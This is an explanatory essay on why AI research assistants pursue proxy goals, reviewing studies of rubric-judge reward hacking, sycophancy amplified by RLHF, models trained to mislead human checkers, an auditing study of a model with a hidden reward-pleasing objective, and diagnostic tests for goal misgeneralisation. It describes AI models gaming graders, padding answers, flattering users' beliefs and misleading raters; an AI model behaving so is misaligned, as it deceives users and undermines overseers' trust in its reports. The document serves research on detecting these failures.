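Suppose a developer writes a rubric for the treatment review, in the version where three small trials conflict. A report earns 3 points for describing what each trial found in people over 65, 2 for summarising the evidence in younger adults, and 1 for a paragraph on limitations. It loses 2 points for making a claim that the cited studies don't support. Ignoring signs, these weights add up to 8.

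A careful report describes the trials and their limitations and makes no unsupported claims, but it leaves out the younger adults. It scores (3 + 1 + 2) / 8 = 0.75, including 2 points for making no unsupported claims. A padded report covers everything on the list but adds that the benefit in younger adults will carry over to older ones, which none of its sources shows. It also scores (3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 0.75, or 8 / 8 = 1.0 if the judge overlooks the unsupported claim.

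| Report | Judge notices the unsupported claim | Judge overlooks it | Rubric has no penalty for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, but omits younger adults | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Padded, with an unsupported claim | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even the tie in the first column is a misspecification, because the unsupported claim could lead the researcher to drop a trial worth running, while the missing summary probably could not. Padded reports could also score higher under a careful judge. If the judge overlooked one such claim in 25, padded reports would average 0.76 against 0.75, and the behavioural selection model predicts that training would come to favour them.

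### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate a judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a cheap and fairly weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies, which had no influence on the training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the model before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

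Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three reference judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

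These figures cover only new credit, so they don't mean that 65% of the model's whole score was undeserved. By the end of the weak-judge runs, though, most of the new credit was for improvements that the panel didn't find in the answers. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. A better judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.316. The researchers also trained two larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the weak judge. The panel rated their answers more highly, but the share of undeserved new credit still rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the small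 model.

The panel's members are language models, so they could be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and the models agreed with the experts about as well as human graders typically agree with one another. The estimates are also conservative because they count only unanimous rejections.

The researchers then had a language model sort all 53,447 undeserved credits by the kind of mistake the judge had made. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred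 in almost the same proportions for both.

In the treatment review, a judge might make the first mistake with a report that names three trials but gives results for only two. It might make the second with a report that lists the participants' ages but doesn't point out that one trial had hardly anyone over 65. It might make the third by giving credit for side effects in older patients when the report covers side effects only in general. In each case the report earns points for being close to the right subject, and an assistant whose goal is to gather papers on the topic will nearly always write reports that are close to it.

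### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

Even a perfectly accurate judge would have to work from an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the starting model's answers with the final model's answers from the medical run with the strong judge. The reference panel compared each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. The panel preferred the final model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. The paper's breakdown, which leaves out ties, implies figures of 86% and 82%.

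When the judges worked without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the evaluation on HealthBench, whose questions and rubrics were not used in training.

| Quality | Change after training, on questions like those in training | Change after training, on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
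| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Under 9% went to being correct or to leaving something out. No one can list every way a review of a treatment could mislead, but it's easy to list what a good one should mention. Over training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of content criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

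Answers that met more of the content criteria contained more incorrect claims, though the proportion of claims that were incorrect was no higher. A researcher still has more errors to find, in a text nearly three times as long.

The HealthBench column is also evidence that the habit carries over. The model wrote longer, less concise answers to questions it had never been rewarded for answering, although the effect was smaller there and the questions were still medical. However, judges working without a rubric were told to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, which may explain some of their preference for the starting model. The researchers also didn't retrain the model on more balanced rubrics, so the link between the rubrics' make-up and the worse answers is only a correlation.

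Developers of commercial models use similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports often give few details. It also describes a failure in which a model repeats a rubric's wording without doing the work, for instance by writing that it has ensured safety. A research assistant could similarly claim to have critically appraised the evidence when it has not.

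### Which flaws training finds first

A real judge has many biases, and nobody knows the true quality of an answer, so it is hard to see when a model starts to exploit a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against its rubric. A second checked for a single chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it. The feature could be certain words, a blessing such as a wish for good health, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout.

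The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with one bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score from the first judge levelled off or fell. In the other two, it did not learn to use blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the special layout in the health questions, perhaps because it almost never produced them by chance.

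The six runs differed greatly in how long the exploitation took to appear. Wang and colleagues explain this with an odds ratio, measured in the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation had begun. Let B mean that an answer has the feature, and T that it succeeds at the task (a score above 0.5 from the first judge). Then

OR = [ P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T)) ] / [ P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T)) ]

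For example, if 60% of good reviews and 30% of poor ones had a long section on limitations, the odds ratio would be (0.6 / 0.4) / (0.3 / 0.7) = 3.5. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good reviews, and a value below 1 means it is more common in poor ones.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
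| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the higher the odds ratio, the sooner the model found the bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in successful answers, training strengthens it along with whatever made those answers succeed. The model then produces the feature more often and receives the bonus more often, which strengthens the feature further. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so training the model to do the task well discouraged it, and the model took at least four times as long to exploit it as to exploit certain words on the same task.

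Six runs of one small model can't establish a general rule. How often the model initially produces a feature could also affect the timing, and the odds ratio doesn't measure that. The pattern did hold when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. Once a model had found a bias, how fast exploitation spread seemed to depend on how hard the feature was to produce. The layout spread slowest, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

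If the same pattern holds for research assistants, the two routes to a proxy reinforce each other. Good reviews tend to have long limitations sections, so even a fair score will strengthen the habit of writing them, much as a fair reward strengthened running right in CoinRun. A judge biased towards long limitations sections then rewards the habit directly. The biases that training exploits first would be the hardest for developers to spot, because good reports also have the features those biases favour.

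### Approval as a score

Human approval is another imperfect score, and the best-known result of training on it is sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who do whatever leaves you satisfied in the short term. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues later found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues found several forms of sycophancy in five assistants.

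*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls an answer sycophantic only when moving towards the user's view makes it worse in some way, such as by leaving out a relevant alternative. The assistant should agree with the researcher's hunch if ten large trials support it. But if the evidence is the three conflicting trials, a report that leads with the favourable one is sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true.

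Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how approval ratings can have this effect. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this changes the probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* as follows:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and every endorsement earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds by exp(0.5β), so the model endorses the belief 40% of the time with β = 2 and 65% of the time with β = 4. If corrections had earned the higher reward, the same training would have made the model more truthful. If the starting model almost never endorsed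 the belief, endorsements would still be rare after training at these values of β.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour sycophantic answers. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. For those questions, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers generated. The same procedure made sycophancy less common on the remaining questions, where the corrections scored higher.

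The reward models probably learned this from people. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) also concludes from that work that people's preferences may reward convincingly written sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. The researcher in the treatment review would be such a rater.

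Training on human approval can reward wrong answers even when the user has no opinion to flatter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check a model's computer programs and its answers to questions about long passages. Both are easier to check than a literature review. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing to these people but no more accurate. They accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

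But approval doesn't explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model already moved towards the claim, and further for a professor than for an unreliable source. When a user objected in conversation without giving a reason, however, base models largely kept their answers, while every later version abandoned them more often. If the objection named another option, most of the finished models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

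A model may therefore first learn to defer to a claim from text in which professors are usually right. That would be a reasonable lesson, and deference would then be a proxy that correct training left in place. Later training seems to add the habit of backing down.

### How much current models defer

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured sycophancy in 18 models, using 349 factual claims on a wide range of topics. For each claim, language models wrote 32 prompts, some from users who seemed to believe it and some from sceptics. Other models then estimated two probabilities, the user's apparent confidence in the claim (*v*) and the confidence that the reply expressed (*c*). For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

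log(c / (1 − c)) = a + b · log(v / (1 − v))

A model's score is the average slope *b* multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means replies don't depend on what the user seems to believe, and a score of 20 means they move about a fifth as far as the user's belief does. The researchers screened out prompts that offered new evidence, since a model should respond to that.

In ordinary conversation, the flagship models of August 2026 scored from 1 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task, such as writing a report, instead of asking a question. Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. For example, suppose a model would express 50% confidence in a claim to a neutral user. If the user instead seems 90% sure, a model with a score of 28 would express 65% confidence, and one with a score of 70 would express 82%.

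Users sometimes want a premise accepted, as when they ask for talking points for a debate, so the researchers counted only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. Their results are relevant to research assistants because most research requests are tasks, and many include an assumption. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that an AI agent's findings could be shaped by a researcher's stated expectation, or by a request for supporting evidence, rather than by the data. An assistant can do the task and still question the assumption. For example, when a user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health statistic, Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number.

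The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores. On tasks, one of the two judging models scored every assistant 6 to 34 points higher than the other did. A low score could also come from a model too rigid to change its answer for anyone.

### Habits that spread beyond the reward

Wang and colleagues also tested their models on benchmarks that offered no bonus for the injected features. After training on health questions with a clean reward, Qwen3-4B scored 47.4 on HealthBench, up from 42.8. With a bonus for self-praise added to the reward, it scored 36.1. On a benchmark of general writing, the untrained model scored 4.5, the clean version 4.1 and the self-praising version 3.3. But a model that had learned to insert certain words did about as well as the clean version on both general benchmarks. A lower score shows that the biased training made a model worse at something outside the training,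 but it doesn't prove that the model was praising its own writing.

A remedy for a bad habit can also generalise in the wrong way. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as a cat's name, where neither option is correct. With one wording, many recent models agreed less when the user added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. The drop did not extend to all leading questions. When the user said they had already settled on an option and then asked if it was better, 105 of the 106 models agreed more, by 24 percentage points on average. Nearly all of them also agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?".

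Parikh can't say what caused the resistance, but points out that training against sycophancy might have used similarly phrased requests. If so, the models could have learned to resist that phrasing rather than to give independent advice. Both would have received the same training score, so this would be a case of goal misgeneralisation arising from training meant to correct misspecified rewards. The models might then still defer to a researcher who writes "I suspect the treatment works", because that sentence doesn't use the phrasing they learned to resist.

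*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration that a model can generalise from particular rewarded habits to the broader aim of pleasing its graders, in an experiment designed to produce that result. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, although the second stage had not rewarded it for doing so. Its behaviour was therefore better described as doing what reward models like than as a list of the habits it had practised.

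The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it was trained. Three teams worked out its objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, like most users of a commercial research assistant, and did not find the objective.

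## How to tell a wrong goal from other failures

Like the auditing team that could only prompt the model, most people who get an unhelpful report from a research assistant can do little more than change the request and read the new reply. Doing this can rule out some explanations for the failure, but not all.

### Four explanations and their tests

| Explanation for an answer that misses the user's purpose | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
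|---|---|---|
| Misgeneralised goal: the model competently pursues a proxy that matched the intended goal in training | Write requests on which the suspected proxy and the research objective call for different answers | The answers follow the proxy |
| Capability failure: the model can't do the task | Add a short instruction on how to do the task | The answers stay poor |
| Reward misspecification: the training score favoured the wrong answers | Score a poor answer and a good one by the developer's original method | The poor answer scores at least as well |
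| Underspecified request: the model didn't know what the answer was for | State the missing purpose and change nothing else | The failure disappears |

The capability test follows from Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts a model as capable if it can do the task well after a little tuning. If adding one sentence to the prompt produces a good review, the model could already do the task. If the review is still bad, a different sentence might have worked, so a tester should try several, or some brief extra training, before concluding that the model is incapable.

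In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) took a more systematic approach, using subtasks to estimate what each model could do and then checking whether it applied those abilities in a larger task that needed them together. Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully apply their abilities on some tasks, especially in gathering information. In the treatment review, the subtasks might be to extract each trial's result, check the participants' ages and notice that two trials disagree. If an assistant passes all of these and still writes a poor review, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, unless the assistant can't combine the parts.

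An assistant can fail to use an ability it has without having a misgeneralised goal. One that stops searching too soon, for example, might do less of everything. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the behaviour to fit some other goal, so evaluators need to test separately whether the assistant is pursuing the suspected proxy.

A tester can easily spoil the purpose test by telling the assistant how to write the review as well as what it is for. Suppose the tester adds both "I will use this to decide whether to run a trial" and "Set out where the trials disagree." If the review improves, the assistant may have lacked information, or it may have had the information and pursued a proxy until someone told it not to.

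The explanations can also combine, as when an underspecified request produces a misspecified reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained using answers written and compared by about 40 contractors. The contractors hadn't written most of the prompts and had to infer what each user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may sometimes have inferred wrongly, in which case they would have rewarded an answer to the wrong question. They also asked the contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. That made the ratings more reliable, but it also removed the requests from which a model could best have learned to ask for clarification.

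Some sources draw the boundaries differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misspecification as a developer or user giving a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, which would cover some underspecified requests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, discusses goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming under one heading. It warns that feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, which is a fault in the score. Keeping the explanations separate matters because they have different remedies. For example, a user can repair an underspecified request with one sentence, but only the developer can repair a faulty score.

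### A two-by-two test

A tester could apply these ideas to the treatment review by varying whether the evidence is plentiful or thin and conflicting, and whether the request states the purpose. Suppose the tester sends 100 requests for each of the four combinations, with every request about a different treatment. All 400 include the researcher's hunch, so its presence can't explain a difference between the combinations. Clinicians then mark whether each report would help the researcher decide about a trial, without knowing which version of the request produced it.

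The table gives the percentage of helpful reports under seven possible outcomes. All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Plentiful evidence, purpose unstated | Plentiful evidence, purpose stated | Thin evidence, purpose unstated | Thin evidence, purpose stated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 92 | 93 | 88 | 90 | 1 |
| Poor throughout | 31 | 34 | 28 | 30 | −1 |
| Poor whenever the purpose is missing | 58 | 92 | 55 | 89 | 0 |
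| Poor only when evidence is thin and the purpose is missing | 92 | 93 | 36 | 88 | 51 |
| Poor whenever evidence is thin | 92 | 93 | 34 | 37 | 2 |
| Partly repaired by the purpose | 92 | 93 | 34 | 62 | 27 |
| Made worse by the purpose | 92 | 93 | 60 | 35 | −26 |

The interaction measures how much more the purpose helps when evidence is thin than when it is plentiful:

interaction = (thin, stated − thin, unstated) − (plentiful, stated − plentiful, unstated)

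With 100 independent reports in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is at most 10 percentage points. An interaction of 2 points could easily be due to chance, but one of 27 or 51 points almost certainly isn't.

If an assistant's reports are poor on all questions, including settled ones, goal misgeneralisation is an unlikely explanation. It requires good performance in situations like those in training, and settled questions are the most similar to those situations here. Probably either the assistant can't write good reports, or its developer rewarded bad ones from the start. A short instruction on how to do the task would help to distinguish these two explanations.

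If reports are poor whenever the purpose is missing, the requests were underspecified. For example, the researcher may have needed to know how large the benefit was, and the assistant had no reason to emphasise that figure. Underspecification could also produce the next outcome, in which the missing purpose matters only when the evidence is weak. When ten trials agree, the report is much the same for nearly any purpose, so a tester who used only settled questions would never see the problem.

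That outcome could also mean that the request contained enough clues to its purpose, but the assistant ignored them and pursued a proxy until an explicit sentence corrected it. To check, the tester could give the same incomplete requests to experienced human reviewers. If about 36% of their reports were helpful too, the information was missing from the requests, whereas if 85% were, the requests contained it.

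Goal misgeneralisation is a serious possibility if an assistant writes poor reports whenever evidence is thin, even when told what the reports are for. Incapacity or a bad training score could also explain this, so the tester needs to run the remaining tests. If, for example, telling the assistant to set out where the trials disagree raises the share of helpful reports from 37% to 90%, then it was capable of the task.

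To find out which proxy the assistant follows, the tester could first reverse the researcher's hunch. If 80% of reports lead with the favourable trial when the researcher expects the treatment to work, and 78% do when the researcher expects it to fail, the assistant isn't trying to confirm the hunch. The tester could then make twice as many studies of younger adults available to the search tool. An assistant whose goal is to gather papers should cite many more of these studies, even though they are no more useful to the researcher than before.

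Only the developer can check the score. If the training set contained no thin or conflicting evidence, and the judge marked the reports on settled questions fairly, then together with the earlier results this would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. The developer should still run the old judge on the new reports. If it scores the confident report above the careful one, those scores can't have caused the present failure, because the judge never gave them in training. But if the developer then added thin evidence to the training set to fix the assistant, the same judge would reward the habit the developer wanted to remove.

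If stating the purpose fixes only some of the reports, there are probably at least two causes. In the invented example, stating it adds 28 percentage points, and something else must explain the remaining gap between 62% and 93%. If stating the purpose makes reports worse, the assistant may be treating it as a hint about what the researcher hopes to read. For example, a researcher who is considering a trial might seem to want encouragement. The tester could check this by stating the same purpose and making clear that the researcher would rather not run a trial.

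### InstructGPT's shoplifting advice

InstructGPT's detailed answer about stealing from a grocery store shows how hard it can be to apply these tests to a real model. The user's purpose was plain, so the request wasn't underspecified. Lack of ability is also an unlikely cause. On a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues found that when the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT models generally produced less toxic text than models without InstructGPT's training. A short instruction could therefore make them more careful, although writing respectfully is a different task from refusing to help a thief.

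The remaining possible causes are the goal the model learned and the score it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the failure to training that prioritised helpfulness. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared more about those. If they are right, the cause is reward misspecification.

The instructions don't settle how raters applied them, though. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and for reasons of cost only one person labelled most of them. The dispute depends on what raters would have done if the model had politely declined to answer. Let *p* be the probability that a rater prefers the shoplifting advice to a polite refusal. The training method pushes the reward model towards scores that satisfy

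r(advice) − r(refusal) = log(p / (1 − p))

If *p* is 0.6, the advice scores about 0.41 more than the refusal, and the score is at fault. If *p* is 0.4, the refusal scores 0.41 more. A model that still gives the advice has then carried over a habit from innocuous questions despite its raters' preference for the refusal, which would be goal misgeneralisation. At 0.5 neither label fits well, because the advice scores the same as the refusal the designers wanted. If the ratings were as noisy as one of InstructGPT's creators guessed, *p* was probably not far from 0.5.

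Two milder errors by the same model show the contrast more clearly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered theories from unnamed experts. They suspect that the training set contained few questions with false premises and that the model generalised badly to them.

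If Ouyang and colleagues are right, the pumpkin answer comes from a misspecified reward. The sock answer fits goal misgeneralisation, in which the model would have learned a proxy such as "explain whatever the question assumes". Ouyang and colleagues don't use that term, and they say they observed both errors but did not measure them. Calling the sock answer goal misgeneralisation would also require evidence that the model could reject the premise with light prompting. A research assistant could make both errors in one report by hedging about a settled result and accepting a mistaken assumption in the request.

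### Does the model have a goal at all?

Some researchers doubt that such diagnoses are possible. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence for specification gaming but called the evidence for goal misgeneralisation speculative. All the examples Hadshar found came from demonstrations rather than systems in ordinary use.

Hadshar drew on interviews with six researchers, including AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* (2023). Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, helped to develop the idea of goal misgeneralisation as a co-author of Shah and colleagues' paper. Krakovna said that deciding whether some language-model examples are specification gaming or capability failures takes judgement, a remark Hadshar applies to models that state falsehoods. Krakovna also said that existing examples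 of goal misgeneralisation show systems behaving in new settings in ways their designers didn't want, but don't show that the systems have learned a goal, because they might only be following a bad rule of thumb.

Hadshar adds that a wrong goal can look like a lack of ability. A system might learn from its training images that tumours photographed beside a ruler are malignant, which would make it good at spotting rulers but bad at diagnosing cancer. The capability test would help here, because accurate diagnoses after brief training on images without rulers would show that the system already had most of the ability it needed. If it had to learn about tumours almost from scratch, it had never been capable of the task.

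Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more general objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result always depends on how the observer describes the goal and the system. In their example, a mouse runs towards cheese, and its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. More detailed descriptions are always possible, and measurement cannot distinguish between them until someone has defined the goal precisely.

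The treatment review has the same difficulty. An assistant described as trying to look thorough might be trying to look thorough to specialists or to non-specialists, or trying to fill every section of a template. For many requests, all three goals would lead to the same report.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a model, since different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a second program to work out from each network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is only limited evidence about language models, because the networks were far simpler and the program was given only their raw weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes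 a method that instead examines an agent's internal activity while it works, looking for its plans and its beliefs about its surroundings. An agent that takes a wrong turn because its internal map is wrong may still have the right goal.

The behavioural definition avoids part of the objection because it doesn't depend on what is inside the model. Hadshar allows for a similar reply, that a sufficiently capable system which behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal workings. Neither reply shows which description of the goal is right.

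Attributing a goal is still worthwhile if it predicts behaviour in untested cases. Suppose an assistant pads its reports whenever evidence is scarce. It may be following a narrow rule, "add more sections when there are few studies", or it may have the goal of looking thorough. A tester could ask for a single paragraph, where extra sections are impossible. The narrow rule predicts nothing in particular here, but the goal predicts a paragraph crowded with trial names and figures, with little room left to explain why the trials disagree. If the assistant writes that paragraph, the goal is the better description. If the padding disappears, the narrow rule is enough, as it probably is for Gopher's needless questions.

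Prediction also makes the choice of description less arbitrary. The difference between aiming to impress specialists and aiming to impress non-specialists matters only if the two goals would lead to different reports for some request, and a tester can then send that request. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness as one tool among others, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

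### What good behaviour in training can show

All these tests use situations that differ from training, and a formal result explains why they must. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let S be the set of situations available for training, U the objective that training rewards, and Ũ some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, in every situation in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and Ũ. In the treatment review, S might contain only settled questions, with U rewarding reports that inform the decision and Ũ rewarding reports that look thorough.

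The paper also requires the two objectives to diverge substantially, meaning that in at least one possible situation, every policy that is best by Ũ does very badly by U. A question with three conflicting trials could be one.

The proof uses an agent that does the best possible job by Ũ in every situation, inside and outside S. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in S is also the best possible by U, so it earns a perfect training score. If the training method might produce any agent with a perfect score, it might produce this one. Outside S, where the objectives diverge, the agent competently pursues Ũ and does very badly by U, so it has misgeneralised its goal even though every score it received was correct.

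The proof shows only that training may produce such an agent. It assumes that the agent has a perfect training score, which no real assistant has, and that the training method has no bias among agents that do equally well. Real methods are biased, but developers seldom know towards which goal. The proof covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

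The paper also proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible in training will give the answers the evaluator would accept, even where it believes something else. Raters who reliably prefer confident reports make predictable mistakes. If raters instead disagree at random, their mistakes may not be predictable, and an agent might still do best by answering honestly. For an ideally capable agent, predictable mistakes in the score therefore guarantee a bad result, while a correct score on ambiguous training creates only a risk of one.

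The result also limits what anyone can infer from a good record. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two goals after an observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | intended goal) / P(observation | proxy goal)

Suppose a developer starts with odds of 3 to 1 that an assistant has the intended goal rather than a proxy goal. If assistants with either goal would write the same reports on settled questions, the odds are still 3 to 1 after a thousand excellent reports on those questions. Now suppose that an assistant with the intended goal would hide a conflict between trials 10% of the time, and one with the proxy goal 70% of the time. Each independent report that hides a conflict divides the odds by 7, so after two of them the odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of the proxy.

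## Writing and editing: when the prose improves and the meaning changes

Editing is a good place to catch a model pursuing the wrong goal, because the draft shows what the author meant. The model is supposed to express that meaning better, but it may have learned to produce polished, balanced text instead. The two goals lead to the same edits when the draft states a moderate view clumsily, but to different edits when the author holds a strong view or chose an awkward qualifier on purpose.

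Suppose the researcher in the treatment review writes, "One small trial found a benefit, and I don't believe it." An assistant might turn this into "Early evidence points to a benefit, although questions remain." The new sentence reads better but leaves out the researcher's disbelief.

Studies published in 2026 found similar changes in essays, scientific passages and personal stories. The studies don't call the cause goal misgeneralisation, and several results have simpler explanations.

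### An essay about money and happiness

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as much or as little as they liked.

The researchers then divided those 55 people by how they had used the model. The 28 light users estimated that it had generated less than 40% of their essay, and the record of their conversation with it was consistent with that estimate. They included 12 people who refused to let the model write any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

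GPT-4o classified each essay as for the claim, against it or neutral. The share of neutral essays was, in relative terms, 68.9% higher among heavy model users than among people who wrote without a model. If 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without a model.

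A model that aims for balanced text would produce this result, but so would the way the groups formed. Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how heavily to use it, and someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let the model write the essay. Random assignment supports comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't, but the 68.9% figure comes from a different comparison.

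Some heavy users also asked for balance, so their neutral essays followed their instructions. One told the model to argue that people need some money but that money alone can't make them truly happy. Another asked for an objective opening followed by a more subjective paragraph.

### Eighty-six essays and five instructions

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second study by using existing drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revise the same drafts, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

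The researchers used five instructions, which they called general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion. They told the model to revise the essay (general), revise it for grammar (grammar), finish it from its first paragraph (completion), or add detail and depth (expansion).

The researchers measured changes in meaning with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that no student's essay occupied. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least,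 averaged 0.48.

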